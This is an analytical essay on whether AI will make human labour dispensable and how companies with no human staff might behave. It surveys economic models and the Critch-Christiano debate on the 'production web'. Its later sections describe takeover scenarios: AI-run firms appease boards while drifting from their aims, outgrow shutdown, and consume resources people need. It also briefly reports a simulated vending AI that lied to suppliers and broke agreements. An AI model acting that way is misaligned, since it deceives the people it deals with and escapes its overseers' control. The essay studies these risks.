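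Some lawyers have looked for ways to do without the director as well. Shawn Bayern, a law professor in Florida, proposed using a limited liability company (LLC), an American type of company whose owners, called members, can arrange its management almost as they like. A person founds an LLC, writes an agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, gives it some money and then resigns as its only member. If the LLC survives without members, the program in effect controls a legal person that can own property and sign contracts.

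The obvious obstacle is that an LLC usually can't continue without members. In Delaware, an LLC with no members dissolves unless somebody steps in to continue it, normally within 90 days. Bayern suggested avoiding this with two LLCs, each the only member of the other. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies were feasible and that states competing for registration fees had little reason to stop them. Other lawyers doubt that a court would accept the arrangement, and apparently none has had to decide.

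A much simpler way around the rule is to pay someone to be the director. In the 1990s, residents of Sark, a Channel Island with about 600 people, held thousands of British directorships for a fee and knew little about most of the companies. A court eventually banned one resident from being a director. Byrnes expects AI-run companies to use much the same arrangement.

Personal liability can make the requirement more than a formality, because people who can lose their freedom or their licence have a reason to read what an AI wrote and refuse to sign it if it looks wrong. The chief executive and finance chief of a company listed in the United States must certify its financial reports, and wilfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison. Companies can't appear in American federal courts without a licensed lawyer. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000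 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

### Jobs and the last person in a function

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 per cent. Using AI could mean anything from drafting letters to automating a department.

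Job losses blamed on AI are visible but still small relative to the whole labour market. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs. The firm counted more than 100,000 job cuts that companies blamed on AI in the first half of 2026. By comparison, American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month.

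Young people may have lost more. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The pattern in France is similar but milder. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no fall in the total number of people employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, according to a November report by Head Topics. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something other than AI, such as a weak economy, explains part of the drop.

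Even a much larger fall in employment would not show that companies had stopped needing people. Suppose a firm uses AI to cut its accounts department from 100 people to five. If the firm cannot produce usable accounts without those five, human labour is still essential to the function, and F(K, 0) in the earlier notation is still zero. But the five might not have much bargaining power, because 95 former colleagues are looking for work.

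Machines have often replaced most of the people in a job but rarely all of them. Farming employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent now, but farms still need farmers. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) found that automation had since eliminated only one of the roughly 270 occupations listed in the 1950 American census, the lift operator.

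Employment in a job can grow even after a machine takes over one of its functions, so the number of workers alone doesn't show which functions still need people. Cash machines took over much of the work of handing out banknotes, yet the number of American bank tellers rose for years afterwards, as banks opened more branches and tellers spent more time selling other services.

A better test is whether the function keeps running for a long time with nobody ready to step in. A company's own claim that it does is not always enough evidence. American prosecutors allege that the founder of Nate, a shopping app, raised tens of millions of dollars by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers were completing them by hand.

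## Could human work stay indispensable as machines improve?

In late 2026 companies needed people in nearly every function, though often only because machines were not yet good enough. In some economists' models of what happens as machines improve, human work stays essential forever, and in others it stops being essential but wages keep rising.

### When labour is an essential input

A standard production function combines machines K and labour L into output Y:

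Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

The number a is the weight on machines, and r determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which measures how easily machines can replace labour. If the elasticity is more than 1, machines can produce something without labour. Otherwise, labour is an essential input.

Suppose a = 0.5 and the economy starts with one unit of machines and one of labour. Output is then 1 and workers receive half of it, whatever the elasticity. The table shows what happens when machines increase from 1 to 100 units and labour stays the same. The wage is the extra output from a little more labour, which is what workers earn in a competitive market.

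| Elasticity | Output | Labour share | Wage | Output without labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 99% | 1.96 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 5.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 30.25 | 9% | 2.75 | 25 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, having a hundred times as many machines does not quite double output, because there are too few workers to go with them, and labour is so scarce that it earns almost all the income. With an elasticity of 2, the economy could make 25 without workers, yet the wage rises from 0.50 to 2.75, which is more than it rises with an elasticity of 0.5, when labour is essential. Workers can therefore become dispensable and better paid at the same time, so whether people will be poor is a separate question from whether companies need them.

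Workers do lose leverage when they become dispensable. If they all walked out, owners would lose all their income at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but only 9 per cent of it, from 27.5 to 25, at an elasticity of 2. In the second case, an employer could pay well for years and still have little reason to fear a walkout.

A falling labour share does not always lower wages. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that in a competitive economy, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When the labour share is above that level, automation that reduces it can increase output enough to raise wages. The American labour share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, and they estimate that the decline since 1954 accounted for about 16 per cent of the growth in real wages.

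The theorem is sound, but the estimate depends on the unit in which capital is measured, because the formula behind it contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked. With $250 of capital per hour and a labour share of 0.6, the main part of the formula implies that cutting the labour share by 1 per cent raises wages by about 2.3 per cent. Measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars implies that wages fall by about 1.8 per cent. Autor and Kausik also warn that wages fall when the labour share declines because companies have gained market power.

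Most estimates of the elasticity are below 1. Autor and Kausik find 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) cite a review of many earlier studies that estimates 0.3. They also note that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computers could easily replace other inputs, their share should have grown as they became cheap.

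On these figures labour is essential, but they are estimated from modest changes involving the machines of the time, and nobody has observed an economy with almost no labour. They measure how useful more machines are when people still do the work that only people can do, so they don't show what happens when machines become able to do that work too.

### When machines take over tasks

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat tasks as the basic unit of production. Making a shirt takes design, spinning, weaving, accounting, transport and sales, and either people or machines can do each of these. Automation moves a task from people to machines, which is different from giving people more machines to work with.

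Suppose workers do 60 per cent of the tasks in an industry and receive 60 of an output of 100. Machines then take half of those tasks, and output rises to 150. Workers now get 30 per cent of 150, which is 45. Output would have had to reach 200 for them to still receive 60. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss of tasks the displacement effect. They call the rise in output, which increases demand for the remaining human tasks, the productivity effect. Displacement always lowers the labour share, whatever the elasticity. Total wages also fall if the machines are only slightly better than the workers they replace.

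Labour's share of income has not fallen to zero after two centuries of automation because new technology also creates tasks for people, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. If new tasks raised the workers' share of tasks in the example back to 50 per cent, they would receive 75 of the 150. About half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the three decades before they wrote, displacement sped up and reinstatement weakened. Reinstatement also depends on people being better than machines at the new tasks when they appear, and AGI would be able to do those tasks too.

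A small change to the production function shows how much this matters. The elasticity stays at 0.5, but the formula is read as combining two tasks, one that machines do and one that people do. The change is to let machines do the people's task too, with some number of machines replacing each worker.

| Machines | Machines needed to replace one worker | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
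| 100 | No number is enough | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.31 | 1.65 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 166.9 | 1.65 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 50.5 | 0.50 | 1% |

In the last row, one machine can replace one worker, so the economy has the equivalent of 101 machines. It puts half on each task and makes 50.5. One more worker adds 0.5, the same as one more machine. Both tasks are still essential, since output is zero without either, but labour is not, since the economy would make 50 with nobody working. A low elasticity between tasks protects workers only while there is a task machines cannot do.

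### Restrepo's result

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) takes this reasoning to its limit. His first main assumption is that some finite amount of computing power, or compute, will eventually be able to do each kind of work. This includes physical work, where computers control machinery. It also includes social work such as therapy, where he supposes that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. His second is that compute keeps growing without limit. He also assumes that markets are competitive and that people and compute are paid according to what they add to output.

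He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else the price of that work rises without limit. He suggests food, shelter, energy, logistics, science and national security as examples. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed quantity without holding back growth or becoming ever more expensive. This might include the arts, hospitality, design, customer support and academic economics.

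All bottleneck work is eventually automated. If people alone did some of it, the amount done would be limited by the population while everything else grew, and using compute there too would soon become worthwhile. People may still do bottleneck work alongside machines, and may do some supplementary work alone, but growth no longer depends on them.

Wages then depend on the cost of compute. If a person's work would take α units of compute to replicate, and a unit of compute adds A to output, the person can earn at most A × α, because at any higher wage, compute would be cheaper. Between the second and third rows of the table, the machines increase a hundredfold and output rises about fiftyfold, but the wage stays at 1.65 and the labour share falls from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

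In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing power grows. He cites estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of up to 10^18 operations a second. If replicating a person's work took that much, the work of eight billion people would be worth 8 × 10^27 operations a second. He puts the world's present computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second. Labour's share would fall below 1 per cent once capacity reached 10^30, and he cites a long-run estimate of 10^54.

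Yet he also finds that total wages never fall below what they were before AGI. If a few workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way, what they made would be worth as much as their old wages. If the economy outside paid them less than that, moving them would raise total output. That is impossible if competition has already put everyone where they add the most, so the economy outside must pay at least the old wage.

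Restrepo concedes that this guarantee can fail if production needs another scarce input such as land, because the people in the zone would have to outbid the AGI economy for it, although he expects AGI to help expand the supply of such inputs. "Before AGI" in the proof also means an economy with no compute at all, and today's workers already earn more than they would there because they work with many machines. In the table, the wage drops from 1.96 to 0.50 once a machine can replace a worker one for one. Retreating to a zone without AGI would not restore the 1.96, because workers would have to leave the machines behind or pay the new, much higher price for them.

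Restrepo finds the same kind of drop on the way to AGI. If scarce compute limits automation, machines take over tasks gradually, people move between tasks and total wages rise. If compute is plentiful and each advance depends on a new algorithm, machines take over tasks suddenly. Workers whose skills are still needed earn a large premium, which disappears as soon as machines can do every task those workers can. This second path looks more dangerous for workers, even though both paths have the same long-run outcome.

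### Does the work run out?

In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), what happens to wages depends on how complex human work can get. They break work down into small tasks of differing complexity, and machines master the simpler ones first. In one scenario, complexity has no limit and there are always enough very hard tasks left for people, so wages may rise forever. In another, there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, and wages collapse when machines reach it.

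Wages can also fall well before that. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. When a task is automated, its workers move into the remaining tasks, and the added competition lowers wages unless investment in machines and buildings raises the value of those tasks quickly enough. Wages fall further if production depends on inputs that nobody can make more of. But if AI also speeds up technical progress, the returns to both labour and capital may rise.

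The answer depends on which scenario one assumes. Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* resembles the scenario with a ceiling. There is little evidence that any task both has no ceiling and stays within human reach. People have finite abilities, and AI systems already prove theorems that mathematicians could not. The scenario with endless human work seems to require that people keep improving or have some advantage other than intelligence.

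None of this helps much in predicting the timing. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models modest, substantial and extreme change up to 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030 and barely affects unemployment.

### Bottlenecks

People who expect human work to stay indispensable often argue that a production process is only as good as its weakest link. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that can invert matrices very quickly, while people must still decide which matrix to invert.

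Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines did some tasks infinitely well. They assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, so no amount of one task can make up for a lack of another. If machines did all the work of today's software industry, about 2 per cent of the economy, infinitely well and at no cost, output would rise by about 1 per cent. If machines did the same for all the cognitive work that people do, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth. Even if machines did 95 per cent of the economy's tasks infinitely well, output would be only about 3.6 times as large.

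In that last case, nearly all income would go to people. The machines' products would be so plentiful that they sold for almost nothing, while everyone would want more of the 5 per cent of work that needed a person. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such work include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal.

The argument fails if machines can also do the last few tasks. In the simulations, the share of income going to capital falls to zero when people keep 3 per cent of tasks for ever and rises to 100 per cent when they keep none. In an intermediate case, the human share of tasks keeps shrinking without reaching zero, and capital's share stays near 36 per cent. If AI improves at the pace of past automation, growth follows almost the same path in all three cases for the next 75 years. A long spell of stable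 growth would therefore be very weak evidence about whether people will keep the last tasks.

The slow pace is uncertain. When Jones and Tonetti assume that machines take over every task and improve throughout the economy as quickly as they have in the computer industry, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060. They also measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a measurement they call heroic. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and the AI industry's dramatic ones to this belief in weak links.

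Automating some of a worker's tasks can make the worker more valuable if the remaining tasks are bottlenecks. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies products whose quality depends on every task, so that the qualities of the tasks multiply. Suppose a worker splits eight hours evenly between two tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours spent on it. The product's quality is 4 × 4 = 16. If a machine takes over one task at a quality of 4, the worker can spend all eight hours on the other, which raises the product's quality to 4 × 8 = 32. The worker's pay can rise as a result. But if the machine can later do the second task at a quality of 8, the product's quality is still 32 without the worker, who is no longer needed.

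Two replies to Restrepo suggest where lasting bottlenecks might be. *Moravec's paradox* is the observation that perceiving and moving, which people find easy, can take far more computing than logic, which they find hard. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this to his model and finds that people could keep essential physical tasks for a very long time, and forever if compute stops growing or no amount of it is enough. Either condition would contradict one of his two assumptions. If compute keeps growing and the tasks need a large but finite amount of it, his result still holds but takes longer to arrive.

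*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still be needed to decide what machines should aim at, check their work and take responsibility for it. Without enough checking, AI agents would produce work that looks valuable but isn't, and it would slowly fill the economy. Companies already have this problem, since AI judges tend to accept poor work. But checking is itself a task that machines could learn to do reliably. If they did, people would be needed only to take responsibility, and that need depends on the law and on whom people are willing to trust.

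### Comparative advantage

A second defence of human work is that people could still have good jobs even if AI became better than them at everything, as long as compute is limited. The economist Noah Smith makes this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published on Noahpinion. In his example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour by doing a doctor's work, or $2,000 by doing an electrical engineer's. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. The AI is five times better at medicine, but using it there means giving up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medical care, so the human sees the patient. The human has a comparative advantage in medicine, meaning that the human gives up less in other work for each dollar of medical care produced.

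The principle is correct, and it explains why highly capable people hire assistants, but it doesn't determine how much the assistant will earn. As compute becomes plentiful, the engineering projects worth $2,000 run out and the extra compute goes to less valuable work. Suppose the same amount of compute is eventually worth only $50 an hour in its best remaining use. A fifth of it could replace the human doctor, so no clinic would pay the doctor more than $10 an hour.

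Smith replies that a society made rich by AI will want more of everything, which raises the value of compute, so using compute for one task will always mean giving up other valuable work. In Restrepo's model, the value of compute does settle at a fixed level above zero, but wages also settle at a fixed level while the economy keeps growing. Restrepo also explains why, contrary to the simple example, AI would not leave whole fields to people. AI would be like a very large country trading with a very small one. The large country usually makes both goods itself and sets their prices, and the small country can still sell its work, but only at those prices.

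Smith acknowledges that his argument fails if AI and people compete for the same scarce inputs. People need energy and land, as data centres do, even though they don't need compute. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but most disappeared because the land and care they needed became more valuable in other uses. When Noahpinion republished the essay in 2026, Smith added that the real danger is AI using so much land and energy that too little remains for people, and he called for laws to limit how much data centres can use.

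Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* models how a fixed input, such as land, can lower wages. Suppose land earns 10 per cent of income, and AGI multiplies the supply of labour and machines by a thousand while the amount of land stays the same. In the essay's model, wages would halve. Technology that doubled productivity would cancel the loss, and the author expects progress to offset such losses for some time. But in the very long run, the author expects innovation to slow as it nears physical limits, while land and energy stay scarce. The author guesses there is a one-in-three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a two-in-three chance that they will within 100.

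Those odds are guesses, and the essay says people could still live well on dividends or public support. Its logical point that comparative advantage is compatible with a wage too low to buy food is hard to dispute. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise notes that the principle does not guarantee a minimum level of pay or enough jobs for everyone who wants one.

A single firm might not assign work by comparative advantage. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several in a row. In a claims process, for example, AI might handle steps one, two, four and five, while a person is slightly better at step three. Using the person means stopping the software, explaining the case and checking what comes back. If the improvement isn't worth the extra time, the firm will give the AI step three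 as well, even though the person has the advantage there.

### Demand for human service

Some buyers want to be served by a person, which no improvement in machines can supply. Diners have been able to order and pay on a tablet or a phone for more than ten years, which in theory automates waiting tables. Yet the United States still has 1.9 million waiters, according to EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, and their number is officially forecast to fall by only 1 per cent over the next decade. The restaurant chain Olive Garden provides tablets and still employs waiters.

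The economist Alex Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, he defined it as goods and services whose value comes partly from human involvement. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas compares it with life before industrialisation, when it was hard to separate a product from the person who made it. If machines make ordinary goods almost free, a person's attention may be one of the few things still scarce.

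Even a mild taste for human work could keep the labour share high. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, gives a formula for how satisfied people are with K units of machine-made goods and L units of human work:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

People in this example can do without human work, and machine-made goods can give them up to ten times as much satisfaction as human work can. But each further unit of human work or machine-made goods adds less satisfaction than the one before. With one unit of each, human work makes up 9 per cent of total spending. Its share rises to 52 per cent when machine-made goods increase to 5 units, and to 99 per cent at 10 units, because people then have nearly all the machine-made goods they could want. Forethought, the research group that published the essay, explains that machines can become very numerous, but there is never more than one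 worker per person.

That result depends on people running out of uses for what machines make. If machines keep providing new things that people want, such as longer lives or journeys into space, spending may never shift to human work. Trammell himself concludes that the labour share will probably approach zero eventually. Demand for human work also disappears if people stop caring whether a person serves them. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Surely most would not, though they might still want a person to sit with the child.

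*The Skill Content of AI* (Wong, 2026) argues that AI learns from records of what people have written and done but has no experience of its own. In Wong's model, some work depends on having that experience, so AI would never take it over, however cheap compute became. Wages for that work would even rise, for the same reason that a string quartet costs more than it did a century ago although it plays no faster: musicians have to be paid enough not to take other jobs. This protection lasts only if customers can tell real experience from a good imitation, or care about the difference. It also helps workers only if other jobs still pay well, which full automation would put in doubt.

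Human service could keep many people employed without giving them much leverage. A restaurant can replace one waiter with another, and if most other work disappeared, many people would apply for the job.

### Needed by the economy or by a company

All three defences concern the economy as a whole. Labour can be essential to the economy without being essential to a given company, or the other way round.

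Take the case in which machines do 95 per cent of all tasks and people do the rest. Almost all income goes to workers, and a general strike would stop the economy. But these workers might all be employed by hospitals, nurseries and electrical contractors, while every mine, bank, carmaker and software firm ran without staff. The automated firms would still depend on human work indirectly, because their customers would earn wages and their suppliers might employ electricians. But they would have no employees who could refuse an order or tell a journalist what they had seen.

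Conversely, human work can be essential to a company even when it is supplementary for the economy. Restrepo writes that today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but that in the world of AGI, where living standards no longer depend on anyone's work, "we would not be missed". A theatre would still need actors in that world, and audiences might miss them if they stopped performing.

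Companies decide whether to automate by looking at their own wage bills, so when workers earn a high wage because they are needed, their employer has a reason to replace them. Dizikes (2026), in *Study: Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages*, reports on research co-authored by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which found that US firms since 1980 have often aimed automation at employees who earned a wage premium, meaning more than the usual pay for workers like them. As with the $550 machines in the worked example, the company can gain while society loses, and the workers who bargained most successfully are replaced first.

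Companies may also keep people they could do without. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) considers workers who value knowing that their work matters. A machine that could replace them takes away some of that value even if nobody installs it. If wages adjust fully, the employer has to raise pay to make up for the loss, which makes the machine more attractive. If wages adjust only partly, the workers keep their jobs but bear some of the loss themselves.

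*Why I'm worried about job loss*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that firms use whatever combination of inputs gives the most output per dollar, and that many workers lack the judgement or inside knowledge that would make them worth keeping alongside AI. A permanent need for nurses elsewhere in the economy does not change that calculation for an insurance company. The insurer's former clerks may find work as nurses, at good wages if nurses are scarce, but the insurer will then deal with them only as customers.

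## What would companies do if they needed no human staff?

A company with no employees would probably behave much as before at first, because it would still have customers to please, owners who expected dividends and laws to obey. Pessimists think that competition would then weaken these constraints one by one, and that nobody would be left inside the company to object.

### From no workers to no people

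In 2012, Kuipers imagined a corporation, perhaps in finance, with no human workers or shareholders. He thought companies might work towards this if they saw human labour only as a means to an end. He also doubted that shareholders have much hold over a large company. Raising "shareholder value" mostly means building up the company's own assets, and the company loses those assets if shareholders cash out, so it has a reason to persuade them not to. Kuipers feared that people would be subjugated like dairy cows rather than go extinct. But farmers keep cows for their milk, and a company that needed nothing from people would have no such reason to keep them.

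*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by the AI risk researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger, describes how corporations could come to operate without people. In their scenario, idealists set up autonomous corporations to make finance or supply chains more efficient and transparent. Similar corporations later take up mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the others with raw materials. If some combination of them could maintain and expand itself without people, humanity would lose its "trade leverage", because those corporations would no longer need anything that people could withhold.

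People can lose leverage without coming to harm, but Critch and Krueger expect harm because a large machine economy would consume resources and produce waste, and people can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. They think the side effects would be dangerous unless the leading companies agreed to protect people for reasons other than people's economic output. No single developer would have built the whole economy, so nobody would be responsible for making it safe. The firm in the worked example ignored $200 of damage to its neighbours because it didn't need their consent, and everyone would be in the neighbours' position in this economy.

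### The production web

Critch turned the idea into a story in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It starts with software that analyses a company's cash flow, workflows and messages to help its managers. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their job, including settling quarrels between staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies do best by dealing with one another, because they negotiate faster and more inventively than companies with human managers. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, and manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, begin to trade mainly among themselves. One of these firms develops a version of the software that can do engineering work, including on itself. Within a few years, most companies in this "production web" have replaced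 all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

For a while people do very well because goods are plentiful and cheap, so nobody stops the process. The main test under competition law in the story is whether consumers are worse off, and they are not. The companies pay one another in digital currencies, which leaves auditors with few records to follow. Each company aims, roughly, to produce as much as possible, but its real aims are whatever its software learned in the early boom, and nobody can read them. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people are sure, they depend on the companies for basic needs, and the factories are too well defended to shut down. The companies no longer have to keep anyone happy, and they gradually use up or destroy resources that people need but machines don't, including farmland,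 drinking water and even the oxygen in the air.

Critch tells the story in several versions. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, regulators demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more of them and grow rich, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. His main point is that every version ends the same way. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. For example, a group of friends walking to a restaurant will usually get there whoever leads, even if one stops to look in a shop window. Likewise, persuading one company to keep its managers would change little if a rival then took its business. Slate Star Codex's ascended economy, which Critch cites as a forerunner, also didn't require anyone to intend harm.

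*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a newer scenario in which human owners speed up the process because they want the returns that the fastest companies earn. An automated steelmaker finds that automated suppliers quote a price in seconds while human ones take hours, and within months it buys only from the automated ones. A chief executive who insists on human approval for major decisions loses deals to faster competitors, and her shareholders revolt over the poor results.

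The early steps in these stories are easy to believe because companies already replace staff and suppliers to save time and money. The later steps, in which companies with human owners destroy what their owners need to survive, are harder to explain.

### Why would the companies stop serving their owners?

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, put that question to Critch in the comments on the 2021 post. He supposed that every company's AI was intent-aligned, meaning that it tries to do what the people it acts for want. Such a company could automate everything, join the production web and produce as efficiently as any other, and it would pay the proceeds to its shareholders. If food and oxygen ran short, the shareholders would want more, and their AI would work as hard to secure it as it had to build factories. Christiano could not see when an aligned company would stop benefiting its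 owners.

Critch answered that boards would give up control gradually. In this scenario, an automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that its decisions are what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board accepts this to keep up with other companies. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch points to competition law as one obstacle.

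In a simple example, two companies each earn 100 and each board values its control over the AI at 10, so each has a total of 110 if both keep their checks on it. If only one drops its checks, it loses the 10 but takes 15 of the other's profit, which leaves it with 115 and its rival with 95. If both drop them, each has 100. Each board therefore does better by dropping its checks, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if both had kept them.

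Christiano thinks the AI in Critch's story is plainly misaligned. In his view, central examples of what alignment research tries to prevent include a system that keeps its board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants, and one that takes someone's property and doesn't return it on request. Another reader asked why the automated chief executives wouldn't warn their boards about where the race was heading and help arrange a truce, since an AI able to run a multinational should be able to explain a prisoner's dilemma.

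Critch objected to treating alignment as a matter of yes or no, because small errors can compound. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero, and even 10,000 times brings it down to 0.37. But this applies to a company only if each error builds on the last and nobody corrects them. An AI that is slightly wrong in a different direction each day would not drift far.

Despite their disagreement, both expected competition to tempt companies into relying on AI that wasn't good enough. Christiano said that people would be fairly happy with misaligned systems that pleased the board and passed audits, so commercial pressure might not make AI safe. The risk, then, is that an AI could be good enough to run a profitable company but not safe to leave alone. This happened on a very small scale in 2026, when the most profitable manager in the simulated vending competition lied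 to suppliers and broke agreements.

A weaker part of Critch's story is his suggestion that the parts of rival societies most devoted to production would cooperate so well that they would overwhelm the societies they came from. Christiano asked for an example. An American manufacturer that gave its know-how to a Chinese competitor would lose business, but one that sold it for the highest price would benefit its American owners. Critch replied that highly automated companies would be better at finding deals that suit both sides. That may be so, but it doesn't explain why the owners wouldn't benefit from those deals.

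Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, argued that governments would step in even if boards could not agree. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined output of over $40 trillion, and China over $14 trillion. These powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided nuclear war with one another. If honest AI advisers told their leaders that the present course would kill everyone, including them, only a few governments would have to agree to stop it. Shulman acknowledged that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could act.

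Critch still thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would race each other into extinction this century. Shulman thought the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but probably wouldn't.

Shulman's argument is persuasive about extinction, because leaders would be saving their own lives. It is much less persuasive about smaller harms. Governments were slow to ban leaded petrol, for example, and a leader who would act to avoid dying might do nothing about a company that made other people poor.

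### What a small disadvantage costs

Christiano also argued that preserving what people value would cost very little. Critch worried that companies with no aim except growth would outcompete those that spent money on people. Christiano replied that this would happen very slowly. He wrote that if everyone else saves 99 per cent of their income and you save 95 per cent, your share of the world will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

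The fall is smaller. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, yours multiplies by 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, so your share falls by about 31 per cent. It would halve only after the economy had grown about 28 million-fold. This correction helps Christiano's case, because spending a little on human welfare costs even less than he said.

But the result depends on saving nearly everything. Christiano puts today's global saving rate at about 25 per cent. The table shows what happens to people who save at various rates while everyone else saves 99 per cent.

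| You save | Your wealth multiplies by | You keep this much of your original share |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900 | 69% |
| 50% | 105 | 1% |
| 25% | 10 | 0.1% |

Someone who saves 25 per cent becomes ten times richer while their share of the world's wealth falls to a thousandth of what it was. Whether this is a disaster depends on what they want to buy. For things machines can make more of, such as furniture, what matters is that they are ten times richer. But if the price of land rises in step with the whole economy, they can afford only a thousandth as much land as before. This makes the last step of the production web a little more plausible, since people could lose farmland to richer bidders even if nobody wished them harm.

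The example also assumes that everyone earns the same return. If you saved 95 per cent but earned a tenth less on your investments than others did, you would keep 28 per cent of your share instead of 69. "Slowly" also refers to the amount of growth, not the number of years. A 10,000-fold expansion takes about 310 years at 3 per cent a year, but only 35 years at 30 per cent.

So Christiano is right that a company can survive without abandoning its owners or making them give up their values. But his example doesn't show that the owners will care about anyone else. People with no savings also gain nothing in it, because the 6,900-fold growth only multiplies what people have already saved. Taxes could change that, and Christiano noted that they usually move far more from high savers to low savers than the gap in his example. But then people would be relying on the government rather than on the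 companies.

### Implicit alignment

The production web involves companies whose AI has the wrong aims. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose control gradually even if no AI system tried to take power. They extend the argument about companies' need for human workers to the economy, the state and culture.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people keep institutions roughly aligned with human interests in two ways. They do so explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly because institutions need their work and thought. It is hard to tell how much this implicit alignment contributes, because nobody has seen a large institution that works without it. A conference version of the paper, *Position* (2025), warns that if implicit alignment disappears, the result could be an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence.

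Workers would first lose their pay, and with it their influence as customers. Companies would also replace the people who make decisions, including investment decisions, and firms that kept a person in charge would lose ground to firms that didn't. Automated companies would then have the money and the motive to press for laws and attitudes that favour more automation, which would make them richer still. A government might ordinarily correct market failures, but the companies would be influencing it at the same time.

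AI could also make existing harms worse. Human salespeople get tired, and some have scruples about selling to an addict. One of the paper's authors said in a later discussion that an organisation that relies on people can do only what people can think of and are willing to do. A company without staff would have neither limit. This point is stronger than the one about pay because it would still apply if the government replaced everyone's wages.

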